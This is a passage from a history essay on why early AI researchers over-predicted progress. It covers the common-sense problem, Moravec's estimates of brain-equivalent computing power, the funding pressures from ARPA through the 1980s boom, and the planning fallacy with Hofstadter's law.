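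McCarthy is the best example of a researcher whose views changed. In 1963 he reportedly had a ten-year goal, but in 1972 he gave a far wider range. Between those dates, in 1969, he and Hayes wrote that even describing a naive, commonsense view of the world precisely enough for a computer was "a very difficult task in itself". In 1983, in a passage that Lenat and colleagues quote, he called understanding common sense "the key problem" facing AI. The order of events suggests that the problem of common sense made him more cautious, though he had met other disappointments by 1972.

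Other researchers did not become more cautious. Simon stood by his predictions, and Lenat, who had thought harder about common sense than almost anyone, still expected to give it to machines in about a decade.

The forecasters could therefore have accounted for common sense and still been overoptimistic. If Simon had accepted in 1960 that a machine would need everyday facts that took 2,000 person-years to write, he could have kept his date of 1980, because two hundred people could write them in ten years. To postpone it by decades, he would have had to know that a program could contain millions of handwritten facts and still not understand a newspaper.

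### Learning common sense from text

Language models acquired much of this knowledge without anyone writing it down as rules. Few texts mention that a toy box is bigger than a pen, but many describe pens in pockets and toy boxes in bedrooms. A network that learns to predict the next word in enough such texts also learns a good deal about size. So the lack of common sense was a serious obstacle for programs built on handwritten rules, but not a permanent limit on machines.

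Researchers have measured the change with tests like the one Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. It uses pairs of sentences like Winograd's about the councilmen, in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In a 2016 contest the best program got 58% of such questions right, not much better than guessing. By 2019 a language model was getting about 90% right on a standard set. Some of those sentences were already well known and may have been in its training data, so WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 newer questions, is a better test. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 got 87.5% on it, compared with about 94% for people. By 2025 the developers of the leading models had mostly stopped reporting scores on tests of this kind.

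Gary Marcus did not think that language models had solved the problem. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, he wrote that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done". Models in 2026 still make mistakes that would surprise a child. But they translate ordinary prose well and work for hours on tasks that nobody has fully described to them, and both require a large stock of everyday knowledge.

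Lenat argued in 1995 that statistics about which words occur together cannot determine which pen is meant. He was right about the statistics available then, but once programs had also learned from billions of other sentences, Weaver's idea of using the surrounding words turned out to be more promising than Lenat or Bar-Hillel had believed. In his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy reported that most AI researchers thought they had to find better ways to represent knowledge before machines could make substantial progress in acquiring it automatically. He expected progress to come in that order too. Language models instead acquired the knowledge first, and researchers are still trying to work out how the networks represent it.

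## Computers a million times too slow, 1976–1998

Learning everyday knowledge from billions of sentences takes an enormous amount of computing, and AI laboratories in the 1970s had very little. Hans Moravec, then a graduate student of McCarthy's at Stanford, thought the shortage of computing was a major reason for the field's disappointing results. The programs he was working on judged distance by comparing two views of a scene, and ran far too slowly for a robot to use. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) he estimated that the computers AI researchers typically used were about a million times too slow to match the human brain.

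### The calculation of 1976

Stanford's researchers shared a PDP-10, a large computer common in AI laboratories. Moravec compared it with the human visual system, because physiologists had worked out what some of the nerve cells near the retina do. They perform simple operations on the whole picture, such as finding edges or movement. He reasoned as follows:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so the brain receives a picture of about a million points. It can process about ten such pictures a second.
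2. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation. If it is equally busy throughout, it performs a thousand operations on each picture, or 10,000 a second.
3. A carefully written PDP-10 program needed at least 10 seconds to perform one operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points, which is about a sixteenth of a million. A million points would take 160 seconds, if they fitted in the computer's memory.
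4. The PDP-10 would therefore need 10,000 × 160 seconds, or about eighteen days, to do what the visual system does in one second. It was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million.

Moravec then reduced the requirement to 100,000 PDP-10s, for vision alone, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. For the whole brain he made a cruder estimate, assuming 40 billion neurons that can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, and again found a roughly millionfold gap.

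He expected the gap to close quickly. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, and he predicted a hundredfold fall in the next five years and a tenfold fall in the five after that. By about 1986, he thought, a million dollars would buy as much computing power as a human brain has.

Moravec compared AI with aviation, where inventors had struggled with weak engines, and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly". The history of aviation does not really support him. In December 1903 Samuel Langley's aeroplane, with a 52-horsepower engine, fell into the Potomac River. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower, after years of learning to control gliders.

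### The calculation of 1998

Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina alone. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Doing this for a million points ten times a second takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS. The PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS, so his estimate of the gap between it and the brain had grown about a hundredfold since 1976.

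The result depends on the assumptions that the retina does nothing important that the vision programs left out, that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that an intelligent program has to do about as much computing as a brain. The third assumption matters most for the early forecasts.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg challenged the second assumption. The retina is unusually regular and nearly flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more. Sandberg estimated how many signals pass between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. That ratio implies between 1 million and 10 million MIPS, which is less than Moravec's estimate, though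 Sandberg thought it showed the estimate was too small. Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, since one large neuron may do the work of many small ones.

These estimates differ by a factor of up to 10,000. If computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, that difference changes a forecast by up to twenty years.

Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each one, so Deep Blue's special chips were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were evenly matched.

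This is weak support, because nobody had measured how much of his brain Kasparov could use for chess. If Deep Blue had needed a tenth of the computing, Moravec could have put the fraction at a three-hundredth. Later programs did need much less. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10, a result that corresponded to a rating above Kasparov's best. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, or about 320 MIPS by Moravec's conversion.

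### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec also argued that AI researchers had hardly benefited from advances in computing. General computing power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to each AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. In the 1950s the few AI centres used some of the largest computers. Later the centres had to spread their money across many more researchers, who bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A computer with about 1 MIPS cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 a few years later and $1,000 in 1990. After that the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs for recognising speech and driving vehicles improved rapidly.

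Chess was the main exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs improved steadily while much of AI seemed stuck, as one would expect if computing power was the limit.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the computation used to train well-known learning programs doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, which would make it about 120,000 times larger after thirty years. This does not necessarily contradict Moravec, because researchers could have trained their programs for longer. A run of ten weeks uses about 100,000 times as much computation as a run of one minute on the same machine. The trend also rests on only 19 programs, too few to rule out a long pause.

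The economist Robin Hanson raised two objections in the 1998 commentary. He first asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one. If it was the typical one, the field could have advanced faster by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered that taking the equipment from 99% of the sites would have given the others a hundred times the power, equal to about seven years of progress, but that the political consequences would probably have cut funding by 90%. He also conceded that computing was not the only limit, since he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error, however good their machines.

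Hanson also pointed out that many researchers had deliberately avoided chess, speech and vision because these needed fast computers. They had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. Progress in chess, speech and vision was therefore little evidence of whether faster machines would help with these other problems. The objection was reasonable in 1998, when Lenat's staff were still writing down common sense by hand. Language models have since weakened it, because they acquired much of that knowledge through very large amounts of computing.

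### What the optimists thought about hardware

McCarthy read Moravec's essay the month it was written and rejected its conclusion. In *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He saw "no guarantee" that the ideas of the time would be adequate even with a billion times the processing power. He conceded that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

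McCarthy's best argument used Moravec's own figures. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each come to 160,000 seconds, so a PDP-10 should process one picture completely in about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If he lacked only speed, he should have been able to demonstrate a program that saw as well as a person, but very slowly. McCarthy therefore called it "simply false" that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known.

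McCarthy was right that nobody had such a program. But a slow computer also makes it harder to find one, because a researcher has to try many versions, and a program that learns has to process many examples. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, learned from about 1.2 million pictures. A PDP-10, at 44 hours per picture, would have needed about 6,000 years to go through them once.

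A PDP-10 also seems unlikely to have been enough for a human-level program. By Moravec's figures, its main memory held about 9.4 million bits, roughly two novels' worth of English. The program would have had to keep nearly all its knowledge on much slower disks.

Minsky had expressed a similar but more tentative view in the 1961 panel discussion with Pierce. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying that, "although I doubt it", the IBM 704 might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory. He was more confident that a properly programmed 704 could read print faster than a human, and eventually handwriting too. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.

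Arthur Samuel, who wrote the draughts program, went further in 1962. He suspected that existing machines could already outdo people in most mental activities "were we but smart enough to write the right kinds of programs". He quoted this remark in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (1983), a talk looking back on his forecasts.

None of the three said that an existing computer would definitely be enough. Moravec recalled in 1976 that many early researchers had suspected their machines were much too small, but had hoped that clever mathematics and better computers would soon make up the difference. He thought people later avoided the subject partly from wishful thinking and partly because saying that AI needed vastly more computing might make it look impractical and cost them funding.

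### Whether a better estimate would have changed the forecasts

If Simon had accepted in 1960 that human-level AI needed 100 million MIPS, he could not have expected such a machine before 2000. Starting from 1 MIPS, which is generous for a computer of 1960, reaching that speed takes eight tenfold increases, or forty years at one every five years. With Moravec's 1976 estimate of about a million MIPS, the date would have been 1990. Simon forecast twenty years, so the two estimates would have added twenty and ten years to his forecast. No one in 1960 could have been sure how fast prices would fall, but a slower fall would have made both dates later.

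But Simon would also have had to believe that a program needs as much computing as a brain. Researchers already knew that the brain had billions of neurons, but the optimists expected good programs to need far less computing than a brain, as programs for arithmetic and logic did. McCarthy's reaction is the closest thing to a real test, since he saw Moravec's figures and still thought the computers he had might be enough.

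Samuel's case shows that predicting the progress of computers correctly was not enough to predict the progress of AI either. In 1964 he forecast, about correctly, that by 1984 computers might be 100 to 1,000 times as fast, as well as much smaller and cheaper. He also predicted that by then computers would learn from experience and converse freely with people, but admitted that he had "completely missed the mark" on this. He blamed researchers for neglecting machine learning. An alternative explanation is that a thousandfold increase in speed was far too small, which he could not have learned from forecasting computer speeds.

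Even people who thought about hardware could still be optimistic. Good estimated the cost of simulating the brain's neurons and still expected success within the century. Moravec's own predicted dates, most of which he recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), were at first among the most optimistic of all.

| When Moravec made the estimate | Computing needed | When and how he expected it |
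|---|---|---|
| 1974 | About 1 million MIPS | In about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| 1976 | About 1 million MIPS | In about ten years, for $1 million |
| Mid-1980s | 10 million MIPS | By about 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| 1998 | 100 million MIPS | In the 2020s, in a $1,000 computer |

Hans Moravec's 1976 forecast overestimated the computing power that a million dollars would buy in the mid-1980s by a factor of about ten thousand. By the prices he gave in 1998, that sum bought about a hundred workstations with 1 MIPS each. He had started from the bulk price of a bare processor and some memory, and then assumed that prices would fall faster than they had before.

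### The forecast for the 2020s

Moravec's 1998 forecast of processing speed was very accurate. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card released in January 2025 for $1,999, performs about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That is 100 million MIPS if one operation counts as one instruction, and the price is about $1,000 in 1998 money. This comparison makes his forecast look slightly better than it was, because the card reaches this speed only when it does the same calculation on many numbers at once. He was much less accurate about memory, since he expected a brain-like machine to have 100 million megabytes and the card has about 32,000.

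He forecast when the hardware for human-level AI would arrive, which is not quite the same as forecasting when the AI would, although he expected the programs to keep pace. It is too early to judge him on the AI itself, but he has already done far better than Simon, Minsky or Good. Models in 2026 do a great deal of skilled intellectual work, but no robot has a person's all-round competence, and the decade has four years left.

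Moravec also foresaw that companies would train programs on big computers and then copy the results onto small ones, but he greatly underestimated how powerful the big ones would be. He suggested they might be a thousand times as powerful as the computer in a robot. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, then the most of any known model. A machine a thousand times as powerful as Moravec's $1,000 computer would need about 160 years to perform that many operations, and a PDP-10 would need about 16 trillion years.

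### What computing power leaves unexplained

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that computing had mattered more than most researchers wanted to believe. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, he wrote, researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods of search and learning eventually did better because they could use the growing supply of computation. Sutton drew this lesson from past cases, of which researchers in 1960 had almost none.

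The growth in computation used for training fits his account. Sevilla and colleagues found that this computation began to double about every six months around 2010, just as neural networks were starting to succeed at tasks that earlier programs had failed at. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. However, some of this growth was a result of progress rather than its cause, because companies spent more on training once they saw that it worked.

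Sevilla and colleagues name data and algorithms as the other two main factors, and say they studied computation because it is the easiest to measure. A laboratory with a modern computer in 1976 would have had very little data to train a model on. The Brown Corpus, the standard computer-readable collection of English text at the time, contained about a million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion words and parts of words.

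The laboratory would also have needed to know how to use the machine. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, researchers would not know how to wire them together to imitate a brain. Researchers did not widely adopt the usual method of training many-layered networks until after 1986. Even Moravec, who predicted the necessary hardware so well, did not foresee how researchers would use it. In his replies to the 1998 commentary, he wrote that more specialised ways of controlling and learning seemed much superior to neural networks for robots.

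## What researchers promised their funders, 1958–1988

Moravec thought some researchers avoided discussing how slow their computers were because the subject might cost them funding. Researchers may also have forecast early success because they needed the money. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the field's health depended on persuading rich sponsors that "spectacular success was just around the corner".

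Funding could have produced optimistic forecasts in two ways. Researchers may have given sponsors earlier dates than they themselves believed, or sponsors may have preferred researchers who were already optimistic. For example, if one researcher honestly expected human-level AI in 1 year, another in 2 years, and so on up to 100, the average forecast would be about 50 years. If a sponsor funded only the 20 most optimistic, the average in the funded laboratories would be about 10 years.

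If researchers exaggerated to get money, their claims should be boldest in grant proposals and more cautious in private. If sponsors chose them because they were already optimistic, their claims should be much the same everywhere, and their optimism should predate the funding.

### Grants with few conditions

The first AI projects were cheap. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research paid for most of Newell and Simon's work until the early 1960s. At MIT, Jerome Wiesner, who ran a military-funded laboratory, gave McCarthy and Minsky a room, two programmers, a secretary and a card-punching machine. In return, they agreed verbally to help supervise six graduate students.

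Funding grew after 1962, when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened a computing office under J. C. R. Licklider. ARPA soon financed Project MAC, an MIT project on computers that many people could use at once. About a third of the project's $2.3 million a year went to AI, with few specific objectives. That third was roughly $770,000, or a hundred times what the Rockefeller Foundation had given for the whole Dartmouth workshop. ARPA also supported Stanford, Carnegie and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where researchers built the robot Shakey. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that ARPA awarded this money without holding a formal competition or requiring any particular result.

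Newell recalled in 1984 that nothing like ARPA's support had been "in our wildest imaginings". He and Simon made their predictions in 1957, five years before that support began, so they can hardly have been seeking it. They already had military sponsors, but they were addressing a society of operations researchers. Simon's 1960 forecast appeared in a volume on management. Haigh quotes an even bolder claim from the same year, that machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. Simon was evidently willing to make such claims to readers who had no grants to give.

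Licklider did not demand early dates for human-level AI either. His own 1960 forecast was highly uncertain. He justified AI to ARPA as key to improving military command and control systems. Those systems could be useful long before anyone built a human-level machine, so a researcher who wanted his support probably did not have to convince him that such a machine was close.

Licklider favoured people he knew. He had taught at MIT before he joined ARPA, and he later went back to run Project MAC. The people he knew there were optimists, but that does not mean he chose them for their optimism.

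### The MIT proposal of 1970

If researchers exaggerated to win money, their proposals should show it. *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970) sought money to build robots that could see what they were handling, programs that could understand ordinary text and stories, and tools for applied mathematicians. Minsky and Papert wrote that a vision program might eventually make sense of a desk littered with books, pens and telephones, or guide a vehicle through unfamiliar terrain. They set no date for human-level AI.

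They were also surprisingly frank about what their programs could not do.

- Existing vision systems worked well only in artificially tidy scenes, with simple objects and few shadows.
- On anything that required an understanding of space, time or people's desires, programs could "hardly approach the competence of a small child".
- They printed a conversation with Winograd's SHRDLU, but warned ARPA both before and after it not to be too impressed. The program would do worse if the user decided to "change the subject", and the sample used most of its vocabulary.
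- The theory behind their new approach was so undeveloped that they could hardly make "plausible conjectures about many key problems".

They also called the large amount of work on perceptrons a "serious deflection" from the goal of AI, and suspected that research on theorem proving was another. These criticisms may have helped their own case, since MIT was pursuing neither method.

Their boldest claim was that a powerful intelligence could find its way in the real world with common-sense knowledge equivalent to "less than a million statements". They wrote that a list of what a program must know to understand one children's story seemed endless at first but was "only large". They expected assembling the common-sense knowledge to take many years, and thought nobody should start until there were convincing prototypes.

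Minsky and Papert's figure of a million statements was far too optimistic for handwritten knowledge. Cyc eventually held at least 25 times as many and still could not learn mostly by itself. At the pace of Cyc's first decade, about 10,000 statements per person per year, ten people could have written a million in ten years. A reader at ARPA might reasonably have concluded that common sense was affordable. But Minsky probably did not invent the figure to please ARPA, because he had already written in a 1968 book that a million well-organised facts should be enough for a very great intelligence.

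Minsky was therefore more cautious with his sponsor than with the readers of his 1967 textbook, whom he told that most of the problem would be solved within a generation. The three years between the textbook and the proposal may explain some of the difference. The proposal is dated December 1970, a month after *Life* printed the forecast that he denied having made. If he did make that forecast to a journalist, he did not repeat it in his request for money.

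In *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1972) boasted to their sponsors that Evans's program had done about as well as fifteen-year-olds on geometric analogies. They then pointed out that it could handle only one kind of problem and did not improve with experience.

These documents come from one laboratory that ARPA had supported for years, and a new group might have had to promise more. The ten-year goal that Moravec reported McCarthy set for the Stanford project would be a good example if McCarthy stated it to ARPA, but Moravec did not say whom McCarthy told.

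### The Mansfield Amendment and the cuts of the 1970s

In late 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct connection to a military purpose. According to Haigh, a 1973 law applied this restriction explicitly to ARPA because of worries during the Vietnam War that the military had too much power over university research. The agency, by then called DARPA (the D stands for Defense), began to want direct military justifications. The National Research Council reports that the change exposed SRI's researchers to heavy criticism, even though their work on planning and vision proved lasting.

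DARPA also cut speech research severely. In the early 1970s it had paid several centres to write programs that could understand continuous speech. Harpy, a program from Carnegie-Mellon, met the main target in 1976 by handling about a thousand words, but the project still had a reputation as a failure. In *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of a 1984 panel discussion, Ron Ohlander of DARPA gave a different explanation for the cut. He understood from colleagues that the agency had sacrificed speech research to newer interests and that most of its AI programme had survived.

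The cuts in Britain were deeper. Lighthill's report criticized general-purpose methods and led to what its online editors call a "massive loss of confidence" in AI, which lasted almost a decade. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended its support at all but two universities. Haigh argues that the Science Research Council had commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. If so, the failure of earlier predictions was not the only reason the money stopped.

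AI as a whole probably did not shrink. Haigh found that the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. The AI researcher and historian Nils Nilsson dates the start of a boom to about 1975. The best-known laboratories probably suffered most, and their members wrote most of the memoirs.

None of these cuts can have caused the founders' forecasts, which came earlier. Fear of further cuts could have made researchers either exaggerate or be more cautious. The scientists who met at Villa Serbelloni in 1972, for example, seem to have played down the effects of their research partly to protect their funding.

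### What Winston admitted

Patrick Winston, who succeeded Minsky as director of MIT's AI laboratory, gave the most direct testimony that researchers exaggerated. In a 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, he recalled that when money for AI was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He feared that a new fad would again raise romantic expectations and end in disappointment.

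Exaggeration could keep increasing because a laboratory that describes its results soberly looks weak beside one that exaggerates, and a laboratory that promises a great deal one year can hardly promise less the next. Winston is also a credible witness, because he included himself and the admission did not help his laboratory.

However, Winston did not identify the exaggerated claims, and his description of the period does not fit the founders' forecasts very well. Money was fairly easy to get at MIT for most of the 1960s and became harder to get in the 1970s, when hardly anyone was publishing dates for human-level AI. He may have been thinking mainly of inflated accounts of what programs could already do, or of how soon they would be useful.

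Lighthill also reported that some publicised predictions had gone further than most researchers expected, and that their failure had embarrassed the others. The researchers who made those predictions may still have believed them. Many of those he consulted about brain research admitted that they had felt a "naive optimism" ten years earlier, which suggests that their optimism was mistaken but sincere.

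The letters Lighthill received in 1972, with their talk of all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s, are more likely to be exaggerated, because his report would influence who got money.

### The bet with David Levy

Some of the optimists risked their own money. In August 1968, at a meeting in Edinburgh, McCarthy lost a game of chess to David Levy, then the Scottish champion, and told him that a program would beat him within ten years. McCarthy and Michie each bet Levy £250, about $600 at the time, that a program would beat him in a match by then. Papert later joined the bet. Levy won the deciding match in 1978 against Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, with three wins, a draw and a loss.

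People who accept an even bet normally think they will probably win, so the bet is good evidence that three men who ran AI laboratories were sincere about chess. It is weaker evidence of what they believed about human-level AI. The stakes were also tiny compared with a research grant, and a public bet is good publicity.

By 1974 McCarthy was less confident. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he wrote that losing his chess bet would disappoint him but not greatly surprise him, and that he did not see how to set a date for master-level computer chess. Although he had reason to exaggerate, since he was defending AI against a report on whether Britain should fund it, he called AI research "only moderately successful" so far, with progress perhaps faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical sciences.

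Other forecasters also had little to gain. I. J. Good ran no AI laboratory, but his forecasts were among the most optimistic. Simon was still defending his predictions in a private letter in 1998, more than forty years after he made them.

At the 1984 panel, Roger Schank, who worked on language at Yale, recalled that about ten years earlier his colleague Eugene Charniak had kept telling him he was promising too much. Schank had replied, "I think I can do them in ten years." He told the audience that the ten years were up, that he had not done what he promised, and that he might not manage it in fifty. He had apparently believed his promises, even in conversation with a friend who did not, though the evidence is his own unflattering recollection.

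The evidence fits the idea that funders selected optimists better than the idea that researchers deliberately exaggerated, at least for the founders. Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy were optimistic before ARPA had an office for computing, and it then gave their laboratories most of its money for AI. But they had founded the field, so ARPA might well have chosen them even if they had been less optimistic. A proper test would compare the forecasts of researchers who were funded with those of researchers who were refused, but nobody seems to have done this. Selection would also explain only why optimists had the best-equipped laboratories and the largest audiences, not what had made them optimistic.

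### The boom of the 1980s

Funding for AI returned in much larger amounts in the 1980s. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford expert-systems pioneer, campaigned for an American response, which he compared to "a kind of space shuttle program". Britain resumed funding AI through its Alvey programme. In 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress direct military applications such as self-driving vehicles. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put its cost at an extra $1 billion over ten years, for computer hardware as well as AI.

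The decade's large sums and fierce competition produced few forecasts of human-level AI. Muehlhauser found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Most of the big claims were about products. Some researchers were less cautious, such as Lenat in his plans for Cyc. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University recalled at the 1984 panel that only five years earlier AI people had talked of how they would "clone the human mind".

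Feigenbaum held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a highly skilled professional. Supporters of expert systems often cited XCON, also called R1, which worked out the parts needed for each customer's computer at the Digital Equipment Corporation. The company reported that XCON and a related program saved more than $40 million a year. When someone at a panel complained that R1 was "fast becoming ancient history" and asked for other successes, R1's designer, John McDermott, named several systems but did not know how much money they saved.

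Drew McDermott of Yale, the critic of "wishful mnemonics", moderated the panel. He described a "deep unease" among researchers who had worked in the field for more than about four years. In his worst case, within five years the self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan would give up, every new company would collapse and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Some people were calling this an "AI winter". McDermott thought such a collapse was unlikely, but he wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

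As McDermott and colleagues record, the panellists disagreed about the danger.

- Schank feared that large companies would put people who had read one book in charge of AI, then blame the field when they failed. A representative of ARPA had told him that the agency had more money than there were scientists to spend it on.
- John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support. In his experience, they expected less of a system than he did.
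- Chandrasekaran expected an "AI dusk", with smaller hopes and better research.
- Ohlander thought there would be many failures but enough successes to keep the money coming. He put the chance of another cut like the one in speech research at "nil".

Most of Drew McDermott's worst case came true. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its money toward high-performance computing, although its speech research went well. The market for expert systems collapsed, partly because companies that had bought them to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its own systems, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM.

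Incentives probably explain more about this boom than about the forecasts of 1957 to 1970. The claims were about software that companies wanted to sell and military machines that DARPA wanted Congress to fund. But the sponsors' optimism did not come only from salesmanship. DARPA had based Strategic Computing on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. Many researchers at the 1984 panel did not share that optimism.

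## The planning fallacy and Hofstadter's law applied to AI, 1979–2014

In the 1970s DARPA, which had paid for much of the founders' AI research, also paid the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky to study how experts' forecasts go wrong. *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), their report, published in revised form in 1979, said that scientists and writers are "notoriously prone" to underestimate how long a project will take, even after missing many earlier deadlines, and called this the planning fallacy. Wishful thinking sometimes causes it, but people also underestimate when doing so hurts them. The fallacy could therefore explain the optimism of someone like Good, who had no laboratory to fund.

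### Inside and outside views

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished information about the case itself, such as the plot of a new novel, from information about how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. A forecaster who relies on the first kind takes what Kahneman later called the inside view, and one who starts from the second takes the outside view.

The inside view tends to produce dates that are too early because a plan can go wrong in many ways, each of them unlikely. Suppose ten things could delay a building, each with a 10% chance and independent of the others. The builder is right that any one of them probably won't happen, but the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. According to Kahneman and Tversky, adding extra time rarely helps enough because people stay too close to their original estimate.

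The standard illustration comes from Kahneman's own life. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls asking everyone to write down how much longer the draft would take. The answers ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert who had just given a similar answer, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

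The team carried on and finished eight years later, and nobody ever used the book. Fox had known enough about other teams to make a much better forecast, but had not applied that knowledge to his own team. Kahneman thinks the accuracy of Fox's figures was a fluke, so he does not treat it as evidence for the outside view.

The story also rests only on memory, and Kahneman (2007) admitted in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking* that he had told it so often that he did not know whether he remembered the event or the story. *Kahneman's planning anecdote*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier published version in which the team's chance of failure was 50%.

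### The thesis students

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, provided better evidence. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were finishing their honours theses, and asked each for an expected, a best-case and a worst-case submission date. On average the students took 55.5 days.

| Forecast | Average prediction | Students who finished in time |
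|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 30% |
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 49% |

The gap between the worst-case forecast and the actual time was small enough to be due to chance. But the average of 55.5 days leaves out four students who still had not submitted a thesis two semesters later, so it understates the delay. The forecasts were still informative, since students who predicted later dates generally finished later.

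In other experiments, Buehler and colleagues looked at what people thought about while forecasting. One group of students predicted that a computer assignment would take them 5.5 days, and it took 6.8. Only 2% mentioned their own past experience. When 123 other students read about the first group and forecast for them, 48% mentioned the record of the student they read about, and their predictions averaged 8.5 days. These forecasts were no more accurate, because they overestimated the time.

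People who did remember missing a deadline tended to blame something unlikely to happen again. In 1975, Newell and Simon similarly blamed the slow improvement of chess programs partly on how little programming anyone had done. Buehler and colleagues concede that such explanations are sometimes correct, and better programming did improve chess programs.

### Hofstadter's law

The planning fallacy and Hofstadter's law, a joke about the same problem, both reached print in 1979. In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter remarked that people used to expect a computer to be world chess champion in ten years, but ten years later it still seemed more than ten years away. He offered this as evidence for his law: "It always takes longer than you expect", even when you take the law into account.

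Taken literally, Hofstadter's law means that no estimate can be long enough. Kahneman and Tversky's point that people add too little time to their estimates is a more sensible version. Suppose a programmer expects a job to take ten months, but her jobs usually take twice as long as she expects. If she raises her estimate to only fifteen months and the job takes twenty, she will still be five months late.

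The chess forecasts fit Hofstadter's law fairly well. Simon and Newell allowed ten years in 1957. McCarthy and Michie allowed another ten in 1968, when they bet that a program would beat David Levy, an easier target than the world champion. Hofstadter himself misjudged which abilities chess requires, a mistake his law does not address. He guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone would have to be generally intelligent, but eighteen years later Deep Blue beat Kasparov and could do nothing except play chess.

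### Whether ordinary bias is large enough

The simplest way to compare these errors is to divide the actual time by the predicted time. For the theses, the ratio is 55.5 ÷ 33.9, or about 1.6. Hoekenga, in *Mind over Machine*, dates Deep Blue's victory to 11 May 1997, thirty-nine and a half years after Simon's speech. The ratio for chess is therefore about 4. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, a short encyclopedia entry, says Simon acknowledged being off by this factor.

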